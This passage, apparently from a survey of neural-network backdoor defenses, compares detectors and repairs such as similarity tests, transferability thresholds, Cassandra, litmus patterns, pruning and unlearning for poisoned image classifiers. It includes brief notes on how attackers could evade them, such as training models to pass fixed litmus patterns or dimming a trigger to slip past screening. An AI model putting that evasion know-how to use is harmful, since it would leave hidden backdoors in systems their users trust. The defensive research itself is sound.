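Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths, and 0 when they are perpendicular. In the example, the similarity between the universal perturbation and any one image's path is 1/(10 × 1), or 0.1. If a backdoor gives all the images the same shortest path, the similarity is 1.

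Wang and colleagues, a different team from the developers of Neural Cleanse, built a detector on this idea in *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*. They compared the activations that the perturbations cause in the layer just before the network's final classification, not the perturbations themselves. For each class *k*, the method works as follows:

1. Find one mask and pattern that changes the labels of the clean images outside *k* but leaves images of class *k* in that class. A trigger with target *k* does exactly this.
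2. For each image outside *k*, find a separate mask and pattern that moves that image into *k*.
3. Apply the universal and the per-image perturbation to the image separately, and compute the cosine similarity of the resulting activations.
4. Take the median similarity over the images. If it exceeds a threshold, report a backdoor with target *k*.

Both searches penalise large masks, but the method does not use mask size to decide whether a network is backdoored. Wang and colleagues tested it on 85 clean and 85 backdoored networks for CIFAR-10, traffic signs and a nine-class subset of ImageNet, using two to five clean images per class.

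| Method | Clean models classified correctly | Backdoored models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, fixed threshold of 0.7 | 84 of 85 | 82 of 85 |
| Similarity, outlier test over classes | 67 of 85 | 74 of 85 |
| Neural Cleanse, outlier test over classes | 54 of 85 | 48 of 85 |

The second row is the fairer comparison with Neural Cleanse, because both methods use the median absolute deviation and neither needs a threshold suited to these models. Similarity still performs better, but it wrongly flags 18 clean models instead of one. The fixed threshold has some room for error, since any value between 0.54 and 0.896 would have found more than 76.5% of the backdoors and passed more than 82% of the clean models.

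The gap was widest on ImageNet, where the triggers were watermarks. Neural Cleanse found 4 of the 15 backdoors, while the similarity method found 14 with the fixed threshold and 11 with the outlier test. This fits the reasoning behind the method, since a watermark may need a large mask but still moves all images into the target class in the same way.

Very few images are enough. On CIFAR-10, the AUC (the chance that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one) was 0.96 with one image per class and 0.98 with two. Weak backdoors are harder to detect. Wang and colleagues made some by poisoning fewer training images:

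| Training data poisoned | Attack success rate | AUC, similarity method | AUC, data-free variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.7% | 65% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.70 |

When the trigger works on only 30% of images, the other images are less likely to share a route to misclassification, so their individual perturbations resemble the universal one less. Such a backdoor is also less useful to an attacker.

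DF-TND, the data-free variant, starts from random noise, searches for a change that strongly activates the network's last hidden layer, and checks which class's raw score rises. In one backdoored network, the target class's score rose by at least 600, while no score in a clean network rose by more than 10. Wang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.99 on ten clean and ten backdoored models per dataset. DF-TND did far worse in the much larger benchmark by Yu and colleagues, so its early results evidently depended on the attacks and networks chosen.

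### Transferability between images

In their paper on two-class models, Xiang and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation that changes one image's label and applied it to another image of the same class, so they didn't need a universal perturbation. The expected transferability (ET) is the probability that, for two random images of the same class, the perturbation computed for the first also changes the second's label. In the example with 100 perpendicular paths, ET is 0, because a step along one image's path brings no other image closer to its boundary. If all images can use the same small trigger, ET should be close to 1.

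Suppose X and Y are two images drawn independently from one class. Two probabilities describe how their perturbations behave:

- P_MT, the mutual-transfer probability, is the chance that X's perturbation works on Y and Y's also works on X.
- P_NT, the non-transfer probability, is the chance that neither works on the other image.

The theorem of Xiang and colleagues connects them to ET:

ET = 1/2 + (P_MT − P_NT)/2

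The proof takes four steps:

1. X and Y come from the same distribution, so X's perturbation works on Y as often as Y's works on X. Both probabilities equal ET.
2. Adding the two probabilities counts the mutual case twice. The chance that at least one perturbation works on the other image is therefore 2ET − P_MT.
3. At least one works unless neither does, so the same chance is also 1 − P_NT.
4. Setting the two expressions equal gives 2ET = 1 + P_MT − P_NT, and halving both sides gives the theorem.

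For example, suppose both perturbations transfer for 10% of pairs, neither does for 60%, and exactly one does for the remaining 30%. Then ET is 0.5 + (0.1 − 0.6)/2, or 0.25.

ET therefore exceeds one half exactly when mutual transfer is more common than non-transfer. This is true of any classifier, because the theorem's proof only involves counting cases. The connection to backdoors depends on a further, empirical claim that most pairs of images need different perturbations in a clean model, whereas one trigger works for both images in a backdoored model. To check the claim about clean models, Xiang and colleagues took 50 pairs of images from each of six clean classifiers. For most pairs, the smallest perturbation that changed the predicted class of both images was larger than the smallest one needed for either image alone.

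A threshold of one half has no units, so it doesn't change with image size, norm or dataset. Because the test doesn't compare classes, it also works on two-class models, where the anomaly index cannot single out either class. To check whether class A is a target, the defender measures ET among images from class B and compares it with one half.

### Why the threshold depends on an imperfect search

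The earlier worked example shows a gap in this argument. The clean classifier predicted A when *a* > 0, and the backdoored one when *a* + 20*τ* > 0. Suppose the B images are spread evenly between *a* = −6 and *a* = −2. In the clean classifier, the smallest perturbation for one image works on another only if the second image is closer to the boundary. This happens half the time, so ET is one half. The same reasoning applies to the backdoored classifier, where *τ* must rise by between 0.1 and 0.3 to change the prediction. With an exact search, ET is therefore one half there too.

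The two classifiers differ only when the search overshoots. If the search can return perturbations up to 0.2 larger than necessary, then in the backdoored classifier, searching from any B image can produce a perturbation that also moves all the other B images by using the trigger. In the clean classifier, an extra 0.2 makes little difference because the required perturbations range from 2 to 6.

| Classifier | ET, exact search | ET, overshoot of up to 0.2 |
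|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Backdoored | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Two further theorems by Xiang and colleagues describe these extremes. As the overshoot shrinks to zero, so does the probability of mutual transfer. If the trigger is no larger than the overshoot, ET is exactly 1. They use the first result to explain why clean models stay below the threshold, but its proof does not assume a clean model. With a perfect search, ET would therefore be at or below one half for backdoored models too. The method works because real searches overshoot by an amount that matters for a trigger but not for an ordinary perturbation. It also repeats the search for each image from random starting points, and counts another image as moved if any of the resulting perturbations moves it. It stops after four rounds without a new success.

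The clean classifier in the example slightly exceeds the threshold because its images differ in only one feature. When images differ in many features, pairs in which neither perturbation transfers become common and pull ET down. Xiang and colleagues proved that one half is an upper bound in a somewhat more general case, where the images of the two classes lie in perpendicular subspaces and the classifier chooses the nearer subspace. The smallest perturbation for an image *c* then removes half of *c* and adds an equally long component in the other class's subspace. It works on a second image *c′* exactly when

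*c′* · (*c′* − *c*) ≤ 0

Mutual transfer also requires *c* · (*c* − *c′*) ≤ 0. Adding the two conditions gives ‖*c* − *c′*‖² ≤ 0, which is possible only if the images are identical. P_MT is therefore 0, and ET cannot exceed one half for any distribution of images. Like the exact column in the table, this result assumes a search that finds the true minimum.

### How well the fixed threshold works

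Xiang and colleagues applied the threshold of one half to their 145 two-class tasks, using 20 clean images per class. They used the additive search for additive triggers and the mask search for patches. They counted a detection only if the method named every target class, and in many models both classes were targets.

| Result | Additive search | Mask search |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models detected | 136 of 145 | 103 of 105 |
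| Clean models passed | 145 of 145 | 131 of 145 |

A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger has to run both searches, and would wrongly flag 14 of the 145 clean models, or about 10%. Most of the missed backdoors were in models trained on larger photographs.

The same experiment tested Wang and colleagues' cosine similarity measure. The best threshold varied with the dataset, as it did for perturbation size, and also with the network's architecture. The threshold of 0.7 that worked well for Wang and colleagues is therefore unlikely to suit every model.

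For models with more classes, the defender treats all classes except the suspected target as one. Xiang and colleagues tried this on nine backdoored models with one, two or three targets each. The highest ET in each backdoored model ranged from 0.65 to 0.99, compared with at most 0.27 in three clean models. Twelve models are too few to estimate an error rate, but the result shows an advantage over the anomaly index in that several targets cannot hide one another. This is because the test scores each class separately. However, the test needs a lot of computation because every image requires several searches of its own.

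### The TrojAI and Odysseus model collections

A detector can also learn from examples what perturbations look like in clean and in backdoored models. This requires many models already known to be clean or backdoored. The TrojAI programme published collections of such models in rounds, each with some models for training a detector and others for testing it. The models in the early rounds classify artificial traffic signs pasted onto road scenes.

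*Odyssey* (Edraki, Karim and colleagues, 2020) added a collection called Odysseus, which has more than 1,000 models for each of three image datasets. About half of the models are clean. The TrojAI figures include only training models.

| Collection | Models | Task | Architectures | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI round 0 | 200 | Traffic signs, 5 classes | 3 | Coloured polygons |
| TrojAI round 1 | 1,000 | Traffic signs, 5 classes | 3 | Coloured polygons |
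| TrojAI round 2 | 1,104 | Traffic signs, up to 25 classes | 22 | Polygons and Instagram filters |
| TrojAI round 3 | 1,108 | As round 2, with training against adversarial examples | 22 | Polygons and Instagram filters |
| Odysseus | 3,460 | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 | 4 per dataset | 47 patterns and several colour filters |

The backdoors in these TrojAI rounds send images from one, two or all classes to a single target. Odysseus also includes many-to-many backdoors, in which the trigger sends each class to a different target, such as each digit to the next one up. Comparing classes is of little use for detecting these backdoors.

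### Attack difficulty and a trained detector

*Cassandra* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) compares models with one another instead of comparing classes within a model. It computes universal perturbations with the original DeepFool loop, which counts any wrong label as a success. This suits many-to-many backdoors, because a perturbation that contains the trigger changes the labels of images from all classes, even though the new labels differ.

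The loop stops once the fooling rate reaches 80%, but the final rate can be much higher, so the sizes of two finished perturbations are not directly comparable. Zhang and colleagues correct for this with a measure they call attack difficulty:

γ = ‖v‖₁ / fooling rate

Attack difficulty is a perturbation's L1 norm divided by its fooling rate. A perturbation with a norm of 1,000 and a fooling rate of 80% has an attack difficulty of 1,250. One with a norm of 1,100 and a fooling rate of 95% is larger but has a lower attack difficulty, about 1,158. In a handful of Odysseus models, attack difficulty separated clean from backdoored models within a few passes of the loop, while neither the norm nor the fooling rate did so alone. In TrojAI round 1, clean and backdoored models overlapped considerably when Zhang and colleagues plotted norm against fooling rate.

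Cassandra therefore also uses the perturbation's appearance, because a backdoored model's perturbation may show local patterns that reflect the trigger. The detector processes a suspect model in four steps:

1. Divide the clean images, 500 in the main experiments, into ten batches and compute a universal perturbation from each.
2. Feed each perturbation, as a picture, to an image-recognition network, which turns it into 1,280 numbers.
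3. Add the attack difficulty as one more number, and let a trained classifier estimate the probability of a backdoor.
4. Average the ten probabilities. Do the same with a second detector for perturbations limited by a different norm, and average the two results.

In an earlier version of the work, Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020) compared Cassandra with Neural Cleanse using five-fold cross-validation. They trained the detector on four fifths of a collection and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this so that each fifth was tested once.

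| Collection | Accuracy, Cassandra | Accuracy, Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|
| Their own MNIST models | 94.4% | 76.6% |
| TrojAI round 0 | 92.5% | 67.5% |
| TrojAI round 1 | 92.0% | 74.0% |

Cassandra had an advantage here because it was trained on hundreds of models made in the same way as the test models, while Neural Cleanse was trained on none. Cassandra's accuracy does carry over to new models of the same kind, with an AUC of 0.98 on round 0 test models that NIST kept secret.

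On the round 0 models, the appearance of a single perturbation gave an accuracy of 77.5%. Using ten perturbations raised it to 85%, adding attack difficulty raised it to 90%, and adding the second norm raised it to 92.5%. In the 2021 version, the detector classified between 77% and 88% of models correctly across the TrojAI and Odysseus collections when it used a single perturbation without attack difficulty. Using ten perturbations added between 4 and 12 percentage points, and attack difficulty improved the result on every collection. The complete detector did better than all earlier methods on the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST parts of Odysseus and about as well as the best of them on the CIFAR-10 part.

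A defender may well receive a network whose architecture was not among the training models. When Zhang and colleagues tested Cassandra on unseen architectures, its accuracy fell by these averages:

| Collection | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| TrojAI round 0 | 13% |
| TrojAI round 1 | 6.4% |
| Odysseus, MNIST | 9.0% |
| Odysseus, Fashion-MNIST | 14.7% |
| Odysseus, CIFAR-10 | 12.5% |

A 13% fall takes a detector's accuracy from about 92% to about 80%. Rounds 0 and 1 contain the same kinds of model, so the smaller fall in round 1 probably comes from having five times as many models to learn from.

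Cassandra doesn't search class by class, so its running time doesn't grow with the number of classes. On Odysseus models it took 15 to 25 seconds, compared with 180 to 240 for Neural Cleanse. It can also use the image-free perturbations of Mopuri and Garg, because it compares models rather than classes. The image-free version beat earlier methods on four of six collections.

Identifying the target class requires a separate search for each class. Zhang and colleagues compute a quick targeted perturbation for every class, divide its norm by its success rate, and look for an outlier. This identified the correct class for 70% of round 1 models. Applying it only to models that the trained detector had already flagged raised the figure to 88.1%.

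### Universal litmus patterns

*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues) uses training models even more directly. A litmus pattern is an artificial image to which clean and backdoored models respond differently. The detector uses the same patterns for every model and analyzes the model's output, whereas Cassandra computes new perturbations for each suspect model and analyzes those. The defender feeds the patterns to the suspect model without adding them to photographs.

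With ten patterns and ten classes, the model returns 100 raw scores. A simple classifier uses these scores to estimate whether the model has a backdoor. Training starts from arbitrary patterns. Each step feeds the patterns to models already known to be clean or backdoored, measures the classifier's error, and adjusts the classifier and the patterns' pixels to reduce that error. A penalty also keeps the patterns smooth.

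Kolouri and colleagues suspect that each pattern turns into a collage of many possible triggers. A backdoored network has learned to treat its trigger as a key feature of the target class, so it responds strongly if the collage contains something similar. To test whether the patterns themselves mattered, they trained the same kind of classifier on models' responses to random noise. They also built a variant of Neural Cleanse that knew the trigger's size and tried every pair of classes. The table shows AUCs, with the best result for noise:

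| Models | Random noise | Neural Cleanse variant | Ten litmus patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, VGG networks | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet networks | 0.58 | not tested | 0.96 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.61 | not tested | 0.92 |

On MNIST, even noise revealed most of the backdoors, so success there is weak evidence that the patterns help. On the other datasets, the patterns made a large difference. The test models had triggers that no training model had, and for traffic signs and TinyImageNet they also had new combinations of source and target class. But all the triggers within a dataset were small patches of the same size. When the sizes differed, with triggers of 7 by 7 pixels in the traffic-sign training models and 5 by 5 in the test models, the AUC was 0.83. With the sizes swapped, it was 0.80.

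Once the patterns exist, testing a traffic-sign model takes about 20 milliseconds, compared with half an hour for the Neural Cleanse variant. However, when Kolouri and colleagues gave an attacker the fixed patterns and the classifier, the attacker could train backdoored models that passed the test. These models still responded differently from clean ones, so a defender who anticipated the attack could retrain the classifier to recognise them.

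Zhang and colleagues argue that litmus patterns adapt poorly to unfamiliar models because the patterns are fixed after training. When they trained litmus patterns on the TrojAI and Odysseus collections, Cassandra did better on all but the CIFAR-10 part of Odysseus. However, the methods differ only in degree, because Cassandra's classifier is also fixed after training and also loses accuracy on unfamiliar architectures.

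### The cost of labelled training models

For most of their datasets, Kolouri and colleagues trained about 2,000 networks. A buyer who wants to check a single model can rarely do this. Training clean and backdoored versions requires a large dataset for the same task, and someone with the data and computing power to train hundreds of networks would have little need to buy one. The training must also be repeated for each task. A litmus detector for ten-class models cannot process the output of a 43-class model, because its classifier expects a fixed number of scores. Cassandra's input has the same form for any number of classes, but Zhang and colleagues leave detectors that work across datasets to future research. Trained detectors suit an organisation that screens many similar models, such as a repository or a testing agency, because it can reuse the same detector for all of them.

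A detector needs fewer examples if it already measures something that rises when a model has a backdoor. Huster and Ekwedike (2021), in *TOP*, used transfer between images as such a signal before Xiang and colleagues proposed ET. *TOP* computes a perturbation of limited strength for each clean image, without aiming at a class, and adds it to every image in the set. It then measures the fooling rate over all combinations and the fool concentration, which is the largest share of combinations that change to any one class. In small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, the fooling rate was 8% for clean models and between 30% and 81% for backdoored ones. Linear classifiers could not properly learn two of the four triggers, so the effect does not require a trigger as simple as a bright square.

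To classify models as clean or backdoored, Huster and Ekwedike combined fool concentrations at several perturbation strengths in a simple statistical model, constrained so that higher values can only raise the estimated likelihood of a backdoor. On TrojAI rounds 1 to 3, the AUC was 0.87, 0.85 and 0.83. With only one clean and one backdoored training model, the AUC exceeded 0.8 on polygon triggers in every round. Estimating the probability of a backdoor reliably required more training models, between 4 and 32 depending on the round.

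Even this method is less accurate when the training models differ from the suspect one. After training on one TrojAI round and testing on another, Huster and Ekwedike measured AUCs between 0.68 and 0.88. An AUC of 0.68 means that a clean model looks more suspicious than a backdoored one in almost a third of comparisons. Edraki and colleagues detect backdoors without training a classifier. They estimate a direction shared by the perturbations of a few images, shift the other images slightly in that direction, and count how many labels change. The defender still has to choose how many changed labels are suspicious, whereas ET uses a fixed threshold of one half.

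## How closely the recovered trigger matches the real one, and what it is good for

A search that flags a class also produces a pattern that makes the model assign images to that class. The defender can use this recovered trigger to block suspicious images or repair the model. But an attacker will use the original trigger, which the defender has never seen, so these defenses work only if the two triggers share the properties the defense relies on. Wang and colleagues could compare the two in Neural Cleanse because they knew the real triggers of their six backdoored models.

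### Same effect, same appearance, same activations

Two triggers match in effect if both send images to the target class. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, define this kind of match precisely. A candidate trigger *z* succeeds if

P( f(T_z(X)) = t ) ≥ τ

Here X is a random image from outside the target class *t*, T_z(X) is the same image with the candidate applied, and τ is the success rate the defender requires. All the triggers that Wang and colleagues recovered worked on more than 97.5% of images, compared with more than 97.0% for the originals. The search optimises for success rate, so a match in effect is the easiest kind to achieve. Many patterns can reach the required rate, so such a match does not show that the defender has found the attacker's pattern.

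The recovered triggers matched the real ones less well in appearance. The table gives the L1 norm of each mask. Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark are the two borrowed face recognisers, named after the shapes of their triggers.

| Model | Original trigger | Recovered trigger | Recovered size as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
| GTSRB | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
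| PubFig | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Trojan Square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

In the first four models, the recovered pattern appeared in the same corner as the white square. Some pixels were missing, and in colour images many of the recovered pixels were not white. In the two Trojan models, the recovered pattern differed from the original trigger in both position and appearance.

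Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, measured how similar the recovered and real triggers look by the average pixel difference, which is the sum of the differences between the two patterns divided by the number of pixels. When the real trigger is small, even a useless pattern scores well on this measure. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a blank pattern differs from a 4 by 4 white square in only 16 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels, so it scores 0.02, close to the perfect score of 0.

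Comparison with harmless patterns helps to interpret such scores. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) makes this comparison for agents trained by reinforcement learning, whose triggers are sequences of behaviour. The recovered sequences were closer to the true trigger than sequences sampled from a clean model were.

To compare activations, Wang and colleagues picked the 1% of neurons in the network's second-to-last layer whose responses to clean images and images with a trigger differed most. The backdoor still worked when they set all the other neurons to zero. The last column below gives the rise in activation caused by the recovered trigger as a share of the rise caused by the original.

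| Model | Clean images | With recovered trigger | With original trigger | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 | 85% |
| GTSRB | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 | 87% |
| YouTube Face | 137.21 | 1,003.56 | 1,172.29 | 84% |
| PubFig | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 | 68% |
| Trojan Square | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 | 40% |
| Trojan Watermark | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 | 45% |

A recovered trigger can evidently work with less than half of the original's internal effect. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, by Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), helps explain why. They computed the average shift that a patch trigger causes in the representation just before a CIFAR-10 network's final layer. Adding 60% of this shift to the representations of clean images raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90%.

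### Why the search returns a compact substitute

Wang and colleagues give two reasons why a recovered trigger can look different from the real one. The network may not learn the trigger's exact shape and colour, so a slightly different pattern can be more effective than the original. The search also penalises size, so it removes any part of the trigger that isn't needed to activate the backdoor.

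A small calculation shows how the penalty works. Suppose each of the 16 pixels in a white square raises the target class's score by 1, and the image that is hardest to move starts with the target class 10 points behind its only rival. The full square then puts the target class 6 points ahead, with a probability of 99.8%. If the mask has total size *s* and the penalty weight is 0.05, the search minimises

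ln(1 + e^(10 − s)) + 0.05*s*

The minimum is at *s* ≈ 12.9. The target class is then only about 3 points ahead, but its probability is still 95%, and adding the last three pixels would increase the penalty by more than it would reduce the first term. If some pixels have a stronger effect than others, the search keeps those and drops the weaker ones. The penalty that makes the target class an outlier therefore also makes the recovered trigger match the real one less closely.

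The recovered triggers differ more from the real ones in the Trojan models because of how those models were made. The attackers chose certain neurons inside the network, designed a trigger to excite them as much as possible, and trained the network to connect those neurons with the target class. Wang and colleagues argue that this also affects other neurons, so a wider range of patterns can activate the backdoor, and the search finds the smallest pattern.

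The search can also return something unrelated to the trigger. Sun and colleagues found that, on face recognisers, Neural Cleanse tended to produce a face in place of the trigger.

### Filtering images and pruning neurons

A defender can use the recovered trigger to find the neurons involved in the backdoor and monitor them while the model is in use. Wang and colleagues built a filter that rejects an image if the average activation of these neurons exceeds a threshold. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of images with the original trigger in each of the four white-square models, but 4.3% and 28.5% in the two Trojan models, where the activations matched poorly. A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a model in regular use. If one image in a thousand carries the trigger, the filter rejects about 50 clean images for every image with the trigger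 that it receives.

Pruning disables neurons permanently by setting their output to zero. Wang and colleagues started with the neurons that responded most strongly to the recovered trigger and stopped when that trigger no longer worked. In the traffic-sign model, they had to prune about 30% of the layer. The top 1% of neurons were enough to activate the backdoor, but lower-ranked neurons could still activate it after those were pruned. Pruning this much reduced attack success to nearly zero and accuracy by about 5 percentage points. In the YouTube Face model, accuracy fell from 97.55% to 81.4%, because the layer has only 160 neurons and many of them also help to recognise faces. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked better, reducing attack success to below 1% and accuracy by less than 0.8% in all four white-square models.

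In Trojan Square, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. A defender can measure only the first figure, and would wrongly conclude that the repair had mostly succeeded.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means retraining the model on images that carry the recovered trigger but keep their correct labels, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger. Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the original training data (all of it for PubFig), stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of these images, and trained for one pass. For comparison, they repeated this with the original trigger and with clean images only. The table shows how often the original trigger still worked.

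| Model | Before repair | Recovered trigger | Original trigger | Clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.00% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.00% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

In the four white-square models, retraining on clean images alone barely weakened the backdoors, so the recovered trigger was responsible for the repair. It worked nearly as well as the original trigger on MNIST and GTSRB, but on the two face datasets the attack still succeeded 6% to 7% of the time. The Trojan models were also repaired using recovered triggers that looked little like the originals, but this is weak evidence that such triggers work, because clean images alone removed most or all of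 these backdoors.

The largest loss of accuracy was 3.6 percentage points, on GTSRB. Retraining on clean images lowered accuracy even more there, so the trigger was not the cause. In the Trojan models, accuracy rose from about 71% to about 79% because retraining restored accuracy lost in the attack.

The method needs more data than detection does. A tenth of the MNIST training set is 6,000 images, but a defender who bought a finished model may have only a few hundred.

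One round of unlearning can also leave other triggers in place. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions in a traffic-sign model, all with the same target class. A single round of searching and retraining found and removed only one of them. After three rounds, none of the nine worked on more than 5% of images, so repeating the search after each repair is worthwhile. The TrojAI final report by Reese and colleagues also lists several triggers for one class as a weakness of trigger inversion.

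### Does a precise match matter?

Sun and colleagues explain why earlier researchers put little effort into recovering triggers accurately. Detectors often identified the correct target class but returned a pattern unlike the trigger, and retraining with that pattern still repaired the model. Sun and colleagues give the example of BAERASER, which, according to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), recovers trigger patterns with a generative model and then adjusts the network's weights to erase its response to them. They also acknowledge that if the defender knows the target class, retraining with randomly generated images as triggers reduces attack success to below 30%.

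The Isolate Trigger paper argues that recovering the trigger precisely matters, especially against attackers who hide it among an image's ordinary features. Its method trains a generator to move an image away from its own class rather than towards a chosen one, which makes the generator less likely to draw the target class's features. A mask then restricts where the pattern may appear. To make the mask, the method perturbs different parts of the image and compares the suspect model's responses with those of a model trained on the defender's clean data. It keeps the locations where the difference is moderate, on the theory that networks respond most to ordinary features, less to triggers and least to noise.

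Their evidence consists of six combinations of attack and dataset:

| Attack | Average pixel difference | Detection accuracy | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, square | 0.0052 | 0.99 | 0.10% |
| MNIST, two triggers | 0.0026 | 0.99 | 0.04% |
| MNIST, stripes over the whole image | 0.2290 | 0.96 | 2.17% |
| GTSRB, square | 0.0224 | 0.98 | 0.13% |
| GTSRB, stripes over the whole image | 0.2897 | 0.97 | 2.60% |
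| PubFig, coloured square over the face | 0.0708 | 0.99 | 0.22% |

Less precise recovery goes with worse repair, with a correlation of about 0.99. But only the stripes left more than 0.22% attack success, and a trigger that covers the whole image may be harder both to recover and to unlearn. Such a trigger also tends to increase the average pixel difference because it has more pixels to get wrong. Sun and colleagues do not report repairing the same model with several patterns of different precision, which would be needed to show that precision causes better repair.

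Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, come closer to one. They repaired backdoored versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using either the real trigger or a substitute recovered by a method called DECREE. They tried two kinds of repair. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the weights so that the model becomes worse at giving images with the trigger the attacker's label. The other, weight subtraction, first trains the backdoor further and then subtracts the resulting change:

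repaired weights = θ − α(θ′ − θ)

Here θ is the backdoored model's weights, θ′ is the weights after extra training on images with the trigger and the attacker's label, and α is the strength of the repair. The table shows the real trigger's success rate.

| Trigger | Before repair | Gradient ascent, real trigger | Gradient ascent, recovered trigger | Subtraction, real trigger | Subtraction, recovered trigger |
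|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 84.48% | 7.95% | 8.30% | 0.38% | 0.33% |
| Blended pattern | 99.67% | 0.01% | 76.40% | 0.09% | 0.90% |
| Warping of the image | 93.12% | 0.04% | 35.67% | 0.05% | 0.64% |

The recovered trigger failed against the blended pattern when used with gradient ascent, but worked almost as well as the real trigger when used with subtraction. In a larger version of CLIP, however, the patch still worked on 15.28% of images after subtraction with the recovered trigger, compared with 0.14% after subtraction with the real one. Abdelraheem and colleagues also found that the real trigger kept getting weaker after the recovered one had stopped working, so they kept increasing α as long as accuracy on clean images stayed above a set limit. As with pruning in Trojan Square, a defender who stops as soon as the recovered trigger fails may stop too early.

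Abad and colleagues argue that any pattern that activates the backdoor is good enough for detection. Neural Cleanse, for example, flagged Trojan Square even though the pattern it recovered was in the wrong place. For repair, they argue that even the exact trigger is not enough. They retrained networks on correctly labeled images containing the real trigger, which reduced the trigger's success rate to about chance, except when the attack used a different trigger for each image. They then computed a perturbation for each image that moved its representation in the direction the trigger had shifted representations on average. The networks often still assigned these perturbed images to the target class.

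Abad and colleagues conclude that the backdoor survives, but they did not test their per-image perturbations on a clean network. Such perturbations can move images into a chosen class in clean networks too, so their successes may come partly from this ordinary weakness. An attacker would also have to compute a new perturbation for every image, while a trigger can simply be stamped on. Abad and colleagues say that the strongest evidence would be a single perturbation that works across many images, and they leave the search for one to future research.

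Some recent methods try to make repair less dependent on one recovered pattern. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) uses the recovered trigger for unlearning only if its mask is compact. If the mask is spread over the image, the method retrains on clean images instead. This is risky if the search returned a diffuse mask for a patch trigger, since retraining on clean images left the white-square backdoors of Wang and colleagues almost intact. *LoRA as Oracle* also reports that editing the model's response for the wrong class leaves the attack working, so the defender has to identify the target class first.

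*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses a distribution of triggers to train the model to give the same predictions and internal representations with and without a trigger, while limiting how far the weights move from their original values. *InverTune* (2025) uses a recovered trigger to locate the compromised parts of a CLIP model, then repairs them.

### Screening incoming images with a universal perturbation

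A defender who cannot recover the trigger can still screen incoming images. The method in *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* flags any image whose predicted label stays the same when the defender adds a universal perturbation. It needs only two predictions per image and can also remove poisoned images from a training set.

Per-image perturbations work less well for this purpose. If an image carries a trigger, the model labels it as the target class, so a perturbation computed to change that label attacks the trigger itself. A universal perturbation computed from clean images mostly disturbs ordinary features and leaves the trigger working. With DeepFool's per-image perturbations, the detection rate fell as low as 65.22%.

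They compared their method with STRIP, which overlays other pictures on the incoming image and checks whether the predictions stay unusually consistent.

| Dataset | Images with trigger caught | Clean images passed | STRIP: images with trigger caught | STRIP: clean images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.63% | 90.66% | 63.40% | 67.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.76% | 89.82% | 96.32% | 89.57% |
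| GTSRB | 99.91% | 98.85% | 73.95% | 88.80% |

The triggers in this test were faint, which put STRIP at a disadvantage because the pictures it overlays can hide them. The universal perturbation detected more than 95% of images with triggers at every trigger transparency from 50% to 80%, and more than 98% when the trigger was only 2 by 2 pixels.

The method's main weakness is false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 incoming CIFAR-10 images carried a trigger, it would catch all 10 but also flag about 100 clean images. One possible cause is that the universal perturbation follows the backdoor's shortcut and sends most images to the target class. Clean images already in that class would then keep their label, so the method would flag them. They make up 10% of a balanced ten-class dataset, close to the false-alarm rates of 9.3% and 10.2% on the two ten-class datasets. If this explanation is right, the method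 would reject nearly every clean image of the target class.

The method flags a model as backdoored if even one image keeps its label under the universal perturbation. Universal perturbations do not change every label even in clean models, so the method would flag a clean model too. The researchers measured false alarms only on clean images given to backdoored models.

They used small, fixed patterns as triggers, left physical objects to future research, and did not test an attacker who knows about the screening. In the earlier example with the score *a* + 20*τ*, such an attacker could reduce the trigger's brightness to 0.4. An image from class B with *a* = −6 would then score 2 and still be classified as A. A perturbation that lowers *a* by 6 would bring the score to −4 and change the label, so the image would pass as clean.

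## Clean models that look backdoored

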